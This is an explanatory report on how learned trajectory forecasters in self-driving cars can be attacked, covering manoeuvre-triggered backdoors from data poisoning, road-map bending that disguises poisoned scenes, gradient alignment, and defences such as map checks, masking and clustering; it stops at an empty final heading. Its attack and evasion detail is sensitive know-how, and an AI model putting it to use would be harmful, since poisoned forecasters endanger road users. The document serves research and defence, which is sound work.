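# Security of learned trajectory prediction in self-driving cars: how motion forecasts can be manipulated

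## How a self-driving car forecasts traffic, and what an attacker can alter

Trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, estimates where a road user will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these estimates because it has to commit to a path before it can see how the surrounding traffic will move. For example, whether it can merge depends on where the car behind will be when the merge ends. The forecaster is the learned model that makes the estimates, and the planner is the component that uses them to choose the car's path and speed. The self-driving car is called the ego vehicle, and a vehicle whose motion it forecasts is called a target vehicle.

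Forecasters are usually deep neural networks, and research on how to manipulate them is fairly new. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) presented what they described as the first attack on forecasters to take real-world constraints into account. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) attacked the forecaster at an earlier stage, by tampering with its training data.

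### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car's sensors each capture different information about a van in the lane to its left, as *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) explains. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, locates the van accurately, but its points are sparse and its range is typically 50 to 150 m. Radar reaches 200 to 300 m and measures speed directly, but it locates the van less precisely. Cameras capture the edges and colours that let software identify the object as a van.

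Detection software then places a box around the van in each frame, tracking software links the boxes into a history, and the forecaster uses that history to predict where the van will go. Autoware's *Reference implementation* describes an open-source driving stack in which a single perception component handles detection, tracking and prediction, using data from the sensors, the map and the car's own localisation. One of Autoware's forecasting modules is a neural network called SIMPL, which takes the tracked objects, the car's own state and a map as inputs.

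The planner runs next. Autoware divides planning into route planning, modules for situations such as lane changes, intersections and crosswalks, and a validation step that checks for collisions and comfort. The trajectory that passes validation goes to the control software, which operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

Suppose the forecaster wrongly predicts that the van will cut in. The planner brakes to let it in, the van drives straight on, and whoever is following the ego vehicle has to react to a stop with no visible cause. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with almost the same case on a highway. A collision check gives little protection if it relies on the same forecast. But the forecaster runs again at every interval, so a single bad output may not last long enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues therefore also designed attacks that hold the error across several consecutive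 forecasts.

Some companies no longer keep these components separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a "World Decoder" that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car itself. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warned that competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. Autoware has moved partly towards learned planning. According to its *Planning* documentation, the default planner follows rules, and an optional learned planner also uses the tracked objects. Most research on attacking forecasters assumes the older arrangement, in which the forecaster is separate and can be tested on its own.

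### What goes in and what comes out

A forecaster of this kind receives the van only as a short list of coordinates, which give its position, seen from above, at each recent moment. Attack studies commonly use two seconds of history. The forecaster also receives the same kind of list for the van's neighbours, because a car closing on a slower one will probably brake or change lanes. It usually receives a map too. Modern maps for this purpose store lanes as chains of points along the centre line. Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019) observed in *Argoverse* that vehicles generally follow the centre of a lane, so the lane is a strong hint about where a vehicle will go.

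The forecaster outputs another list of coordinates, for the coming seconds. Usually it outputs several such lists, because a car's first metre of motion from a stop line, for example, does not show whether it will go straight or turn right. Many forecasters give each of these candidate futures a probability, so a researcher who needs a single forecast can take the most probable one.

Nobody has to write down the right answers for training, because recordings of driving already contain them. The software splits a recording in two, gives the forecaster the earlier part, and compares the forecast with what the vehicle did next. In *Argoverse 2*, Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) call this the ability to "self-label" data. The driverless-car company Motional describes the same practice in *Technically Speaking*, where an offline perception system automatically labels thousands of hours of driving.

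Using the recorded future as the correct answer is convenient, but it means that anyone who can edit the recording can edit the answer. Chang and colleagues said that their forecasting data was too large for them to verify exhaustively and that it contains some noise and error. They were talking about honest mistakes, but deliberate alterations would be checked no more thoroughly.

### Two tasks with one name

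"Trajectory prediction" can also mean predicting the path of the ego vehicle itself. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that does this from a single camera image, with no tracked neighbours, lane map or set of candidates. The network returns 17 points in three dimensions, spaced every 5 m near the car and further apart beyond 40 m. The images come from the Zenseact Open Dataset, collected in 14 European countries, and the ground truth is the path the car actually took, as recorded by satellite and motion sensors. The paper at one point calls the task "trajectory planning", which is arguably a better name.

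To mislead a forecaster that works from tracks, an attacker has to change how a vehicle appears to move, but a coloured square in the picture can be enough to mislead a network that works from images.

Their error figures are not comparable either. Garg and colleagues score a predicted point by adding the absolute errors along each axis, while studies of tracked vehicles use straight-line distance. A point that is 3 m too far ahead and 4 m too far to the side scores 7 by the first method and 5 m by the second. Garg and colleagues also place their points at set distances along the road, so their score measures the shape of the path but not when the car reaches each point. Forecasts of other vehicles place points at set times, so a forecast with a perfect path but the wrong speed scores badly.

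### How researchers score a forecast

Forecasts for tracked vehicles have two standard error measures. Let e₁, e₂, … eₙ be the straight-line distances in metres between the forecast and the true position at each of n future moments. The average displacement error is ADE = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n. The final displacement error, FDE, is eₙ. A forecast that misses by 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 m at three successive points has an ADE of 1.5 m and an FDE of 3.0 m. FDE is normally larger than ADE because errors grow with time.

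When a forecaster returns several candidates, researchers usually report minADE, the lowest ADE among them. Suppose the forecast above was the most probable one, and the forecaster also returned a second candidate with an ADE of 0.4 m. Its minADE is then 0.4 m, even if the planner acts on the first candidate and never uses the second. This scoring is partly justified, because a sensible forecast of a turn that did not happen should not count as a failure. But minADE overstates accuracy. Chang and colleagues tested a simple method that looks up similar past tracks and copies how they continued. Its error was 3.45 m with one guess and 1.71 m with the best of six. They warned that one good candidate among bad ones gets the same score as a full set of good ones.

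Definitions of minADE vary slightly. Chang and colleagues use the ADE of the candidate with the smallest *final* error, even if another candidate has a lower ADE. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest ADE among the most probable candidates. Neither ADE nor minADE indicates much about how well the car drives. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak relationship between ADE and driving performance.

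Attack studies measure error against different paths, so a large ADE can mean that the attack worked in one study and failed in another. Zhang and colleagues measure against the path the vehicle actually took, so a large ADE means the attack worked. When Messaoud and colleagues test a manipulated forecaster, they measure against the false path the attacker wanted it to produce, so a small ADE means the attack worked.

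### nuScenes and Argoverse

Most of the experiments on tracked vehicles use one of two public collections of recorded driving. nuScenes, which Caesar and colleagues released in 2019, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, about 5.5 hours in total. Human annotators marked the surrounding road users twice per second. Messaoud and colleagues count 32,186 training examples, 8,560 validation examples and 9,041 test examples in the forecasting benchmark, which is cut from these scenes. With so many examples from a few hours of driving, many must show the same street at nearly the same moment.

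Argoverse is larger and more selective. Chang and colleagues searched 1,006 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Miami for vehicles that were turning, changing lanes, crossing intersections or moving in dense traffic, and kept 324,557 five-second sequences, 205,942 of them for training. A successor, Argoverse 2, has fewer but longer sequences. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, still lists all three among the field's main datasets, along with Waymo's. The last row of the table covers *Interaction Prediction*, a forecasting challenge on Waymo's data. Its format shows that two seconds of history is only a convention.

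| Dataset | Seconds observed | Seconds forecast | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Argoverse | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Waymo challenge | 1 | 8 | 10 |

A forecaster on nuScenes predicts twelve future positions from four past ones, while a forecaster on Argoverse predicts thirty from twenty. FDE measures the error at six seconds on nuScenes but at three seconds on Argoverse, so the same FDE would be a much worse result on Argoverse. The crudest method that Chang and colleagues tried on Argoverse, which assumes that every vehicle keeps its current velocity, had an ADE of 3.53 m and an FDE of 7.89 m. Their basic neural network, with one guess, reached 2.15 m and 4.97 m. Later forecasters do better than these 2019 baselines, but an attack that adds a metre or two to the error has a large effect by comparison with them.

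### Three ways in

An attacker can interfere with the training data, the updates that vehicles send to a shared model, or what the forecaster observes on the road.

Poisoning means altering training data or model updates so that the trained model misbehaves. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Messaoud and colleagues assume an attacker who can change only a fraction of the recordings, including the recorded futures, and cannot alter the training procedure or the finished model. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues assume much the same, with a small number of altered scenes. Neither study shows how an attacker would get this access from a car company.

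In these studies, attackers usually poison training data to create a backdoor, a learned response that produces the attacker's output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears and leaves the model's behaviour otherwise normal. Garg and colleagues give the example of a detector that reads street signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign. In trajectory prediction, the trigger can be a manoeuvre, such as a nearby car braking in a particular way. Backdoors are possible because training minimises the model's total error over honest and altered examples together. If the trigger is distinctive enough, the model can fit both, predicting the true future when the trigger is absent and the false one when it is present. An ordinary accuracy test uses clean data, so it will not reveal the backdoor.

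When a company uses federated learning, an attacker can tamper with the model updates. A server sends the current model to selected vehicles, each vehicle trains it on its own recordings and sends back the changed version, and the server combines the results and repeats the process. The recordings stay in the vehicles, which saves bandwidth and keeps the data private, but the server can no longer inspect them. A hostile vehicle can poison its recordings or write arbitrary numbers directly into its update. Garg and colleagues point out that manipulating the update directly can achieve anything that poisoned data can. The standard countermeasure is robust aggregation, a set of rules by which the server limits or rejects suspicious updates.

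It is harder to judge how relevant this is to cars on the road. Garg and colleagues mention that Toyota and Ford were exploring federated learning, which doesn't mean they had deployed it, and the uses mentioned were object detection and turn-signal prediction, not trajectory prediction.

The last point of access is the road, where an attacker needs no contact with the training process. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues studied, the forecaster is unmodified. The attacker drives a car near the ego vehicle along a computed path that looks like ordinary driving, and those positions cause the forecaster to produce a badly wrong prediction. A backdoor triggered by a manoeuvre also depends on the road, because after the data has been poisoned, somebody has to drive the manoeuvre where the ego vehicle can see it.

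In both cases a real car must be able to follow the altered path. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues enforce this with the kinematic bicycle model, a simplified description of a car that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one and assumes that they roll without slipping. A vehicle in this model has to steer along a curve and cannot rotate on the spot, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains. In the version in *AdvDO* (2022), another study of attacks on forecasters, the attacker chooses an acceleration a and a curvature κ at each step, and the car's speed v, heading θ and position (x, y) follow from them over a time step Δt:

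- new speed = v + a·Δt
- new heading = θ + v·κ·Δt
- new position = (x + v·cos θ·Δt, y + v·sin θ·Δt)

With sensible limits on a and κ, the path cannot jump sideways or turn in place. The model does not check whether the path is legal or whether another car is in the way.

### What the attacker wants, and knows

Garg and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it aims only to make the model worse, and its success shows up as a general rise in error. A targeted attack aims at a chosen wrong output in chosen circumstances, and average error is a poor measure of its success. For example, two false forecasts for the van could each be wrong by 2 m at every point, one too far forward and the other too far to the right. Their ADE would be identical, but because the van is in the lane to the left of the ego vehicle, the forecast that errs to the right may put it in the ego vehicle's path, while the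 other may change nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the deviation to the left, right, front and rear separately. From their case studies, they judged that a real effect on driving becomes likely when the average deviation over the forecast reaches half a lane width, about 1.85 m, because the final point then probably lies in another lane. This threshold does not account for the ego vehicle's position.

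Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate directly which small change to the input raises the error most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these parameters but may have other kinds of access. The black-box attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study can run the victim's forecaster as often as needed and uses its outputs to improve the path by trial and error. The attacker in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' study has no access to the victim's model, so the attacker trains a surrogate model, which may have a different architecture, and designs the poisoned scenes against that. This attacker does, however, have the training dataset and the ability to add altered scenes to it, which an outsider would not have.

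## Backdoors set off by a driving manoeuvre

In a study that first appeared in December 2023, Messaoud and colleagues set off a backdoor by simulating a car braking behind the target vehicle. Their poisoned forecaster then predicted that the target vehicle would brake too, or that it would curve to the right, depending on which response they had implanted. The target vehicle's driver plays no part in the attack, so an attacker could brake behind a stranger's van and change a nearby self-driving car's forecast of where the van will go.

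The researchers designed these triggers by hand, using simple formulas. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, by contrast, computed their triggers and disguised the poisoned scenes.

### How the researchers poisoned the data

Before training, the attacker alters some of the recorded scenes by making a vehicle near the target vehicle perform the trigger manoeuvre and replacing the target vehicle's recorded future path with a false one.

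Messaoud and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to 5% to 30% of the training data, a range they took from earlier backdoor research. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, suggest that a dishonest annotator might have such access. This is plausible because car companies often pay outside firms to label their recordings, and nuScenes credits one, Scale AI. An annotator would have less opportunity at a company that labels its recordings automatically. Whether anyone could alter as much as 5% of the data depends on how a company collects and checks it.

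The false path showed the target vehicle either braking or curving. In the braking response, the vehicle keeps to its original route but slows down by an amount that depends on its initial speed. In the curve response, it drifts to the right while its forward motion stays the same. The researchers chose these responses because they differ clearly from the paths in nuScenes, most of which are straight. This makes the backdoor easy to measure, but it may also make the poisoned scenes easier to spot than if the attacker had imitated ordinary traffic.

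The attack targeted Autobot, a forecaster with public code that performs well on nuScenes. Autobot uses attention, a mechanism that weights each nearby vehicle by how much it should influence the forecast. This mechanism can also give weight to vehicles that a human driver would consider irrelevant.

The researchers then tested each poisoned forecaster in two ways. The first test used clean scenes and compared the forecast with the true future. An unpoisoned Autobot with a single guess had an ADE of 3.5 m and an FDE of 7.8 m on this test. A poisoned one should stay close to those figures, because a large increase could alert the company. For the second test, the researchers added the trigger to every scene and compared the forecast with the false path, so a low error means the backdoor works. For the braking response, an unpoisoned Autobot has an ADE of about 8.4 m on the second test, judging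 by the differences the researchers report.

### Position, braking and two cars in step

The researchers first compared several triggers, always with the braking response. The errors below are ADE in metres. Errors against the false path are at a 30% poisoning rate, and the last column gives the highest error on clean scenes that the researchers mention for each trigger.

| Trigger | Error against the false path | Error on clean scenes |
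|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | about 8.4 | 3.5 |
| A car at a set position | about 3.4 | 3.9 |
| A car braking at a random position | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| A car slowing, speeding up and slowing again at a random position | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Two cars moving in step | 2.4 | within 0.05 of the unpoisoned model, at a 10% rate |

For the position trigger, the researchers placed a car 25 m ahead of or behind the target vehicle, following the lane and varying the distance slightly. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the error against the false path was still 5.6 m with the car ahead and 5.9 m with it behind. At 30%, the backdoor worked, but the forecaster also became less accurate on clean scenes.

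A position trigger is hard for the forecaster to learn because normal traffic contains many cars 25 m ahead of or behind another car. The target vehicle drives on in the clean scenes and brakes in the poisoned ones, but the input doesn't distinguish between them, so training can reduce the error on one kind of scene only by increasing it on the other. A position trigger would also be inconvenient for the attacker, because any driver who happened to be in the right spot would set it off.

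Braking alone was a less effective trigger. The researchers put the braking car at a random position around the target vehicle. At a 10% poisoning rate, the error against the false path was above 6.4 m, only about 2 m lower than with no poisoning. At 30%, it fell to 4.1 m, but the error on clean scenes rose above 5 m, which the researchers considered suspiciously high.

They do not fully explain this result, but the data may be one reason. The four past positions in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a car at a steady 10 m/s covers 5 m between them. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the three gaps shrink to about 4.6, 3.9 and 3.1 m. The gaps also vary with initial speed, and when the car can be anywhere, the forecaster has to recognise this faint pattern in any of the surrounding tracks.

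The third trigger in the table supports this reading. The researchers searched the dataset for a rare motion pattern and found one in which a car slows, speeds up and slows again. They inserted it unchanged regardless of traffic speed, and the forecaster learned it better than the braking trigger. The drawback is that the attacker has to drive at the speeds in the pattern.

The forecaster learned the fourth trigger, a second car copying the movements of another vehicle in the scene, better than any of the others. The researchers took it no further because somebody would have to drive two cars in step through real traffic. Chen and colleagues found another difficulty when they used manoeuvres by several cars to attack end-to-end driving systems. A backdoor meant for two cars overtaking together also responded when only one overtook, unless the poisoned data included examples of one car overtaking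 alone, paired with the correct behaviour.

### Braking behind the target vehicle

In the trigger that Messaoud and colleagues studied most closely, a single car brakes at a set position relative to the target vehicle, which one driver can do. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the forecaster already predicted the attacker's false path about as accurately as it predicted the true path in clean scenes.

Two weak signals combine into a strong trigger because few clean scenes contain both, so few contradict the poisoned scenes. Many cars follow at 25 m and many cars brake, but few brake in that particular way in that place. The forecaster also doesn't have to detect the braking pattern in different places, because it always occurs in the same one. The researchers observed more generally that rare patterns made the best triggers. They did not count how many clean scenes contained each trigger, so this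 explanation fits the results but was not tested directly.

Training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the recorded future, whether or not one vehicle influenced the other. This is why the car behind can affect the forecast for the van, even though drivers react mostly to what is in front of them and a van does not normally turn because the car following it has braked.

Unpoisoned forecasters have a similar weakness. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people label each scene from Waymo's dataset, marking every road user that could affect the self-driving car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it. On average, only 13% of road users did. The researchers then deleted all the others and reran three leading forecasters. The minADE changed by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 m per scene, or 25–38% of its original value, although the correct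 trajectory had stayed the same.

Roelofs and colleagues removed irrelevant road users from scenes and measured how the forecast of the ego vehicle's own path changed. In most scenes it changed very little, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in many it improved. These figures cannot be used to predict how well a backdoor will work, because the tests covered the ego vehicle's own path and removed road users where an attacker would add one. They do show that irrelevant vehicles influence the forecast before anyone has tampered with the data.

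### The effect at a 5% poisoning rate

A 5% rate means altering about 1,600 of the 32,186 training examples. The next figures measure how far the forecast is from the true future when the trigger is present, so a larger error indicates a stronger attack.

| Implanted response | ADE before poisoning | ADE after | FDE before | FDE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.5 m | 6.7 m | 8.1 m | 16.4 m |
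| Right curve | 3.5 m | 4.6 m | 8.0 m | 11.7 m |

Messaoud and colleagues used these figures to check that the forecaster had changed its prediction, but the figures are a poor guide to which response is more dangerous. When the forecast has a vehicle braking and it drives on instead, it gets further from its predicted position every second, so the error becomes large even though the forecast keeps the vehicle in its lane. The curve moves the forecast sideways by a smaller distance, but the researchers assumed lanes as narrow as 2.8 m, so an error of a few metres to the side can put the predicted path in the wrong lane.

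On clean scenes, the error rose by less than a metre in both cases, which the researchers regard as a slight increase. From a starting point of 3.5 m, an increase close to a metre would be considerable, and a company that had an unpoisoned version of the same forecaster might well notice it. But a company that has trained only on the poisoned data has no such version. Its test scenes may also come from the same poisoned collection, in which case predicting the attacker's paths counts as accurate.

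Higher poisoning rates helped the attack less than one might expect. Even when every training scene contained the trigger and the braking response, the error against the false path stayed above 2 m. With the curve response, it did not fall far below the error of an unpoisoned forecaster on clean scenes. The researchers think this is probably because the false path depends on the target vehicle's speed and route, so the forecaster has to predict a new one for each scene. The forecaster's normal predictions became much worse only at high poisoning rates. With the curve response, the error on clean scenes did not rise sharply until the rate reached about 70%.

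The researchers also plotted forecasts from two models with a 30% poisoning rate, using one randomly chosen scene for each. In these two scenes, which are only illustrations, the trigger made all of the first model's candidate forecasts much shorter and shifted all of the second model's towards the false curve.

### How minADE can hide a backdoor

The results so far come from a model that predicted one trajectory per forecast. Messaoud and colleagues repeated the experiment with five candidate trajectories per forecast and scored only the best one. The backdoor worked as well as before but was harder to detect from the scores.

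When an unpoisoned forecaster made five guesses, the best one came within 3.3 m ADE of the false braking path and within 2.7 m of the false curve, because one guess happened to be slower than the others or further to the right. With a single guess, the error for braking was about 8.4 m. Counting only the best guess therefore makes clean and poisoned forecasters look more alike, even if the two would lead a planner to act very differently.

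More worryingly, a backdoor might not show up in the ordinary accuracy test. If it changes only the candidates that do not count towards minADE, or gives one of them a high probability, the score stays the same. The researchers suggested this possibility but left it for later work.

The April 2024 version of their paper proposes the miss rate as a clearer measure of success. A forecast counts as a miss if none of its candidates ends within a set distance of the true end point. This gives a yes-or-no result instead of an error in metres, which helps to decide whether an attack succeeded. But a single good candidate is still enough to avoid a miss, so this measure could also fail to detect the same backdoor. A test that weights each candidate by its probability, or looks only at the candidates the planner uses, would be harder to evade.

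### Map checks and masking

Most defences against backdoors come from research on classifiers, which output one label from a fixed list. A defender can take each label in turn and search for a small change to the input that makes the model output it. Forecasters have continuous outputs, so a defender cannot check every possible output this way. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) makes this point about all models with continuous outputs, since the attacker may have chosen any of infinitely many values. The paper proposes a defence for models that take images as input, but does not test it on trajectories.

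Messaoud and colleagues therefore tried defences that use the structure of traffic data. The simplest compares each recorded future with the map and flags vehicles that leave the road. About 5% of clean scenes failed this check. With the curve response, the share rose to 9% at a poisoning rate of 10% and to about 17% at a rate of 30%. Both increases imply that roughly 45% of the false curves left the road.

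If the same proportion held at a 5% poisoning rate, about 7% of all scenes would fail the check, and nearly a third of those would be poisoned. This would help anyone looking for tampering, but deleting every flagged scene would still leave more than half of the false curves. An attacker who knew about the check could also evade it by adding curves only where there was a road to the right.

The braking response passed the check. The share of scenes in which the vehicle left the road fell slightly, to 4% and then to 3%, because a vehicle that slows down on its own route is unlikely to leave the road.

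The second defence, masking, hides part of the input during training so that the forecaster cannot rely on it. The researchers tried three versions. The table shows how much each raised the ADE, first for a forecaster trained and tested on clean data, and then for the backdoor, measured against the false path. An increase in the backdoor's ADE means that the forecasts are further from the false path, so the attack is weaker.

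| What the researchers hid during training | Clean data | Backdoor, 10% rate | Backdoor, 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every past position except the last | 0.02 m | 2 m | 0.3 m |
| A random half of the past positions | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | about 0.1 m |
| Each vehicle other than the target, with a probability of 75% | about 0.1 m | rose to 7.5 m in total | 0.8 m |

Hiding other vehicles worked best. At a 10% poisoning rate, it left the forecaster only about 1 m closer to the false path than one trained on clean data. This is probably because too few scenes still linked the trigger to the false path. If the trigger car is missing from three quarters of the poisoned scenes, only 2.5% of the training data still contains that link. At a 30% poisoning rate, the share is 7.5%, more than the 5% that was enough for the attack without masking.

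By this reasoning, masking should also help against an attacker with a 5% rate, which is the case that matters most, but the researchers report masking results only for 10% and 30%. The small loss of accuracy on clean data may also be misleading, because a forecaster trained mostly without other vehicles might do well on average and still fail in the few situations where another vehicle matters. Roelofs and colleagues found it helpful to use a more careful variant, which randomly drops only road users that people have marked as irrelevant. It requires a lot of labelling, but it would remove a trigger car behind the target vehicle without hiding the car in front.

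### Does clustering save any work?

The third defence is meant to help a person find the poisoned scenes, but it does not stop the forecaster from learning the backdoor. The researchers took 9,041 scenes from outside the training set, some with false paths, and used a standard algorithm called k-means to group the recorded futures by shape. They calculated how many scenes a reviewer must inspect in a group to have a 99% chance of seeing a false path. If half the paths in the group are false, seven scenes are enough, because the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If 90% are false, two scenes are enough.

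According to the first version of the paper, clustering could reduce the number of scenes to inspect from 9,041 to fewer than 200, even at a poisoning rate of 5%. A reviewer who picked scenes at random would need even fewer to find a poisoned one. If 5% of the scenes are poisoned, the chance that n random scenes include at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 99% at n = 90. The clustering estimate also used information that only the attacker has, since the number of scenes to inspect in each group depends on how many of its paths are false.

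The authors seem to agree. The abstract of the April 2024 version states that map checks, masking and clustering do no better than inspecting random samples, although the conclusion still recommends clustering. The abstract may underrate map checks. On the estimate above, a reviewer who looked only at scenes in which a vehicle leaves the road would need to inspect about 12 to find a false curve. Map checks would not help against the braking response.

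A reviewer will therefore soon come across a poisoned scene, but both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises it, which is much harder. Seen from above, the scene shows one car braking and then another, which happens on every busy road. If the reviewer recognises only some of the poisoned scenes, the workload grows quickly, as this calculation for a 5% poisoning rate shows.

| Chance of recognising a poisoned scene | Random scenes needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
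|---|---|
| 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 182 |
| 20% | 459 |
| 10% | 919 |

A car company could review even 919 scenes. But a suspicious reviewer would also flag unaltered scenes and would need a way to tell them from altered ones. After one discovery, the company would still have about 1,600 altered training scenes to remove.

Clustering might still help by putting similar scenes side by side, a benefit the inspection count does not measure. One braking car looks normal, but several hundred cars slowing down by the same formula, each with another car braking in the same place behind it, would look very odd together. The researchers grouped scenes only by the target vehicle's future trajectory. Grouping them by the surrounding cars' movements as well might reveal the link between trigger and response, but they did not try this.

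A company could also compare the tracks with the original camera and lidar recordings, which wouldn't show a car that an attacker had added to the tracks. Messaoud and colleagues mention that an attacker could instead record real driving to serve as both trigger and response. Such recordings would pass the comparison, but producing 1,600 of them would take a lot of driving.

### Later work

The 2023 experiments used one forecaster, Autobot, and one dataset, nuScenes. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article, adds the Argoverse 2 dataset and Wayformer, a forecaster originally developed at Waymo and Google. Poisoning 5% of the training data was again enough to control the forecasts, so the backdoor does not depend on some peculiarity of Autobot or on the four past positions that nuScenes provides. Both studies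 have the same six authors, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment as of October 2026.

The article also proposes a defensive filter that runs while the car is driving. The filter calculates how much attention each nearby vehicle receives in the forecast for the target vehicle and removes any with an unusually high weight. A trigger car behind the target vehicle should stand out, since a car in that position would normally receive little attention. The authors report that the filter neutralises the triggers without reducing accuracy on clean data.

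Some vehicles deserve an unusually high weight, and the filter could wrongly remove them. If a lorry stops suddenly in front of the van, a good forecaster should give the lorry the most weight, and a filter that removed it would cause the kind of mistake it is supposed to prevent. Such emergencies are too rare to have much effect on average accuracy, so the filter needs a separate test on them. It also needs a test against an attacker who designs the trigger to evade it.

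Other researchers have applied the idea to related tasks. *BadHMP* (2024) attacks models that predict how a human body will move, using the motion of one limb copied from another recording as the trigger. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks models that generate video of the road ahead. Its poisoned clips show an oncoming delivery rider who is missing from the following frames, so the model learns to make the rider disappear. Neither paper tests the kind of trajectory forecaster this report covers.

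The 2023 study also tested only the forecast, with no planner to act on it. It added random noise to the triggers to allow for imprecise driving, but nobody drove the manoeuvre in front of a real car, whose software might have lost track of the braking vehicle or misjudged its speed. The braking soon drops out of the forecaster's two-second history, and the forecast should then return to normal. Whether the ego vehicle would do anything dangerous before then depends on how quickly its planner reacts to a single bad forecast.

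## Poisoned training scenes disguised by altering the road map

A map check can catch a false path that curves off the road. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues released an attack in 2023 that evades this check, and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2024. The attacker gives a vehicle in a recorded scene a harmful future path, then bends the lanes on the scene's map to fit it, so that a reviewer sees a car following a bend in the road.

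Another difference is that the attacker drives the target vehicle itself. In the experiments of Messaoud and colleagues, who designed their triggers by hand, a car braking behind a van changed the forecast for the van. Here, the attacker drives in a slightly unusual way near the ego vehicle, and the poisoned forecaster predicts, for example, that the attacker's car will turn towards the ego vehicle.

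### A harmful future that looks like correct driving

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues first compute the trigger, which is an altered past path for one vehicle. They take a recorded scene, choose the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle, and search for small shifts in its past positions that make a forecaster's prediction as wrong as possible. They measure the error by ADE, FDE and the average deviation to the left or right, and use the kinematic bicycle model to keep the altered path drivable. They then pair the trigger with a harmful future.

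A car that swerves towards its neighbour on a straight road would look suspicious, so in the second step the researchers bend the road. Beyond a chosen place, they shift the map's lane points, and the other vehicles on those lanes, sideways by an amount that changes smoothly with distance. They accept a bend only if the harmful path stays on the road and points along the new lane. The method comes from *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021), which bent roads to find scenes that an untampered forecaster gets wrong.

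With the constants that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues chose, their formula moves a lane sideways by 2.4 m after 10 m, 7.5 m after 20 m and 11.5 m after 33 m, and then brings it back. The bend starts with a radius of about 20 m, so a car taking it at 50 km/h would need a sideways acceleration of about 1 g, which is near the limit of ordinary tyres. The researchers check how far a vehicle could travel on the new lanes and shorten any path that is too long.

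### Making ordinary training do the attacker's work

The attacker has to choose the bends before the victim trains the forecaster, but their effect depends on how that training turns out. This makes the choice a bi-level problem, with one optimisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the lane change g that minimises

average of L( F(x′, ℓ; θ(g)), y′ ), where θ(g) = the θ that minimises the sum of L( F(x, g(ℓ); θ), y ).

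F is the forecaster, θ its parameters and L its error. A training scene consists of a vehicle's past x, the lanes ℓ and the vehicle's future y. The trigger is x′, and the harmful future is y′. The first half of the formula is the attacker's goal, which is for the trained forecaster to predict y′ when given x′. The second half is ordinary training, in which the victim fits the forecaster to data that includes bent lanes.

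The attacker would have to train a whole network to test a single set of bends exactly. Improving the bends would mean calculating how each small adjustment affects the result of that training, which *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) calls intractable for deep networks.

Gradient alignment replaces this calculation with one that takes much less computing. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. Each step uses a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, showing how changing that parameter would affect the error. An attacker who controlled the training could compute a gradient for the harmful forecast and use it to update the model directly. Since the attacker controls only some scenes, they alter those scenes until the gradient that ordinary training computes from them points in nearly the same direction. When the victim trains on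 these scenes to fit the data, the updates also move the model towards the harmful forecast.

The researchers measure the mismatch as 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The mismatch is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In a model with two parameters, for example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a mismatch of 0.04, so a step that reduces one error also reduces the other almost as fast.

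*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) used gradient matching to make image classifiers mislabel chosen pictures. Souri and colleagues extended the idea to backdoors. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues follow that backdoor procedure almost line by line, but alter the map's lanes instead of pixels.

The attacker cannot see the victim's gradients, so they compute them on a surrogate model. A surrogate trained only on clean data will respond a little differently from a victim trained on poisoned data, so the attacker periodically retrains it on the altered scenes. The attacker also picks scenes that produce large gradients, because these change the model most.

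In the image experiments, Souri and colleagues altered 1% of the training pictures. Their attack succeeded 34% of the time without either refinement, 59% with retraining alone, 63% with the choice of high-gradient pictures alone, and 85% with both. For forecasters, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested only the choice of scenes. At a 5% poisoning rate, it raised the success rate from 86% with randomly chosen scenes to 91% for a forecaster called HiVT, and from 71% to 89% for another called LaneGCN.

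### Where the 1 m threshold comes from

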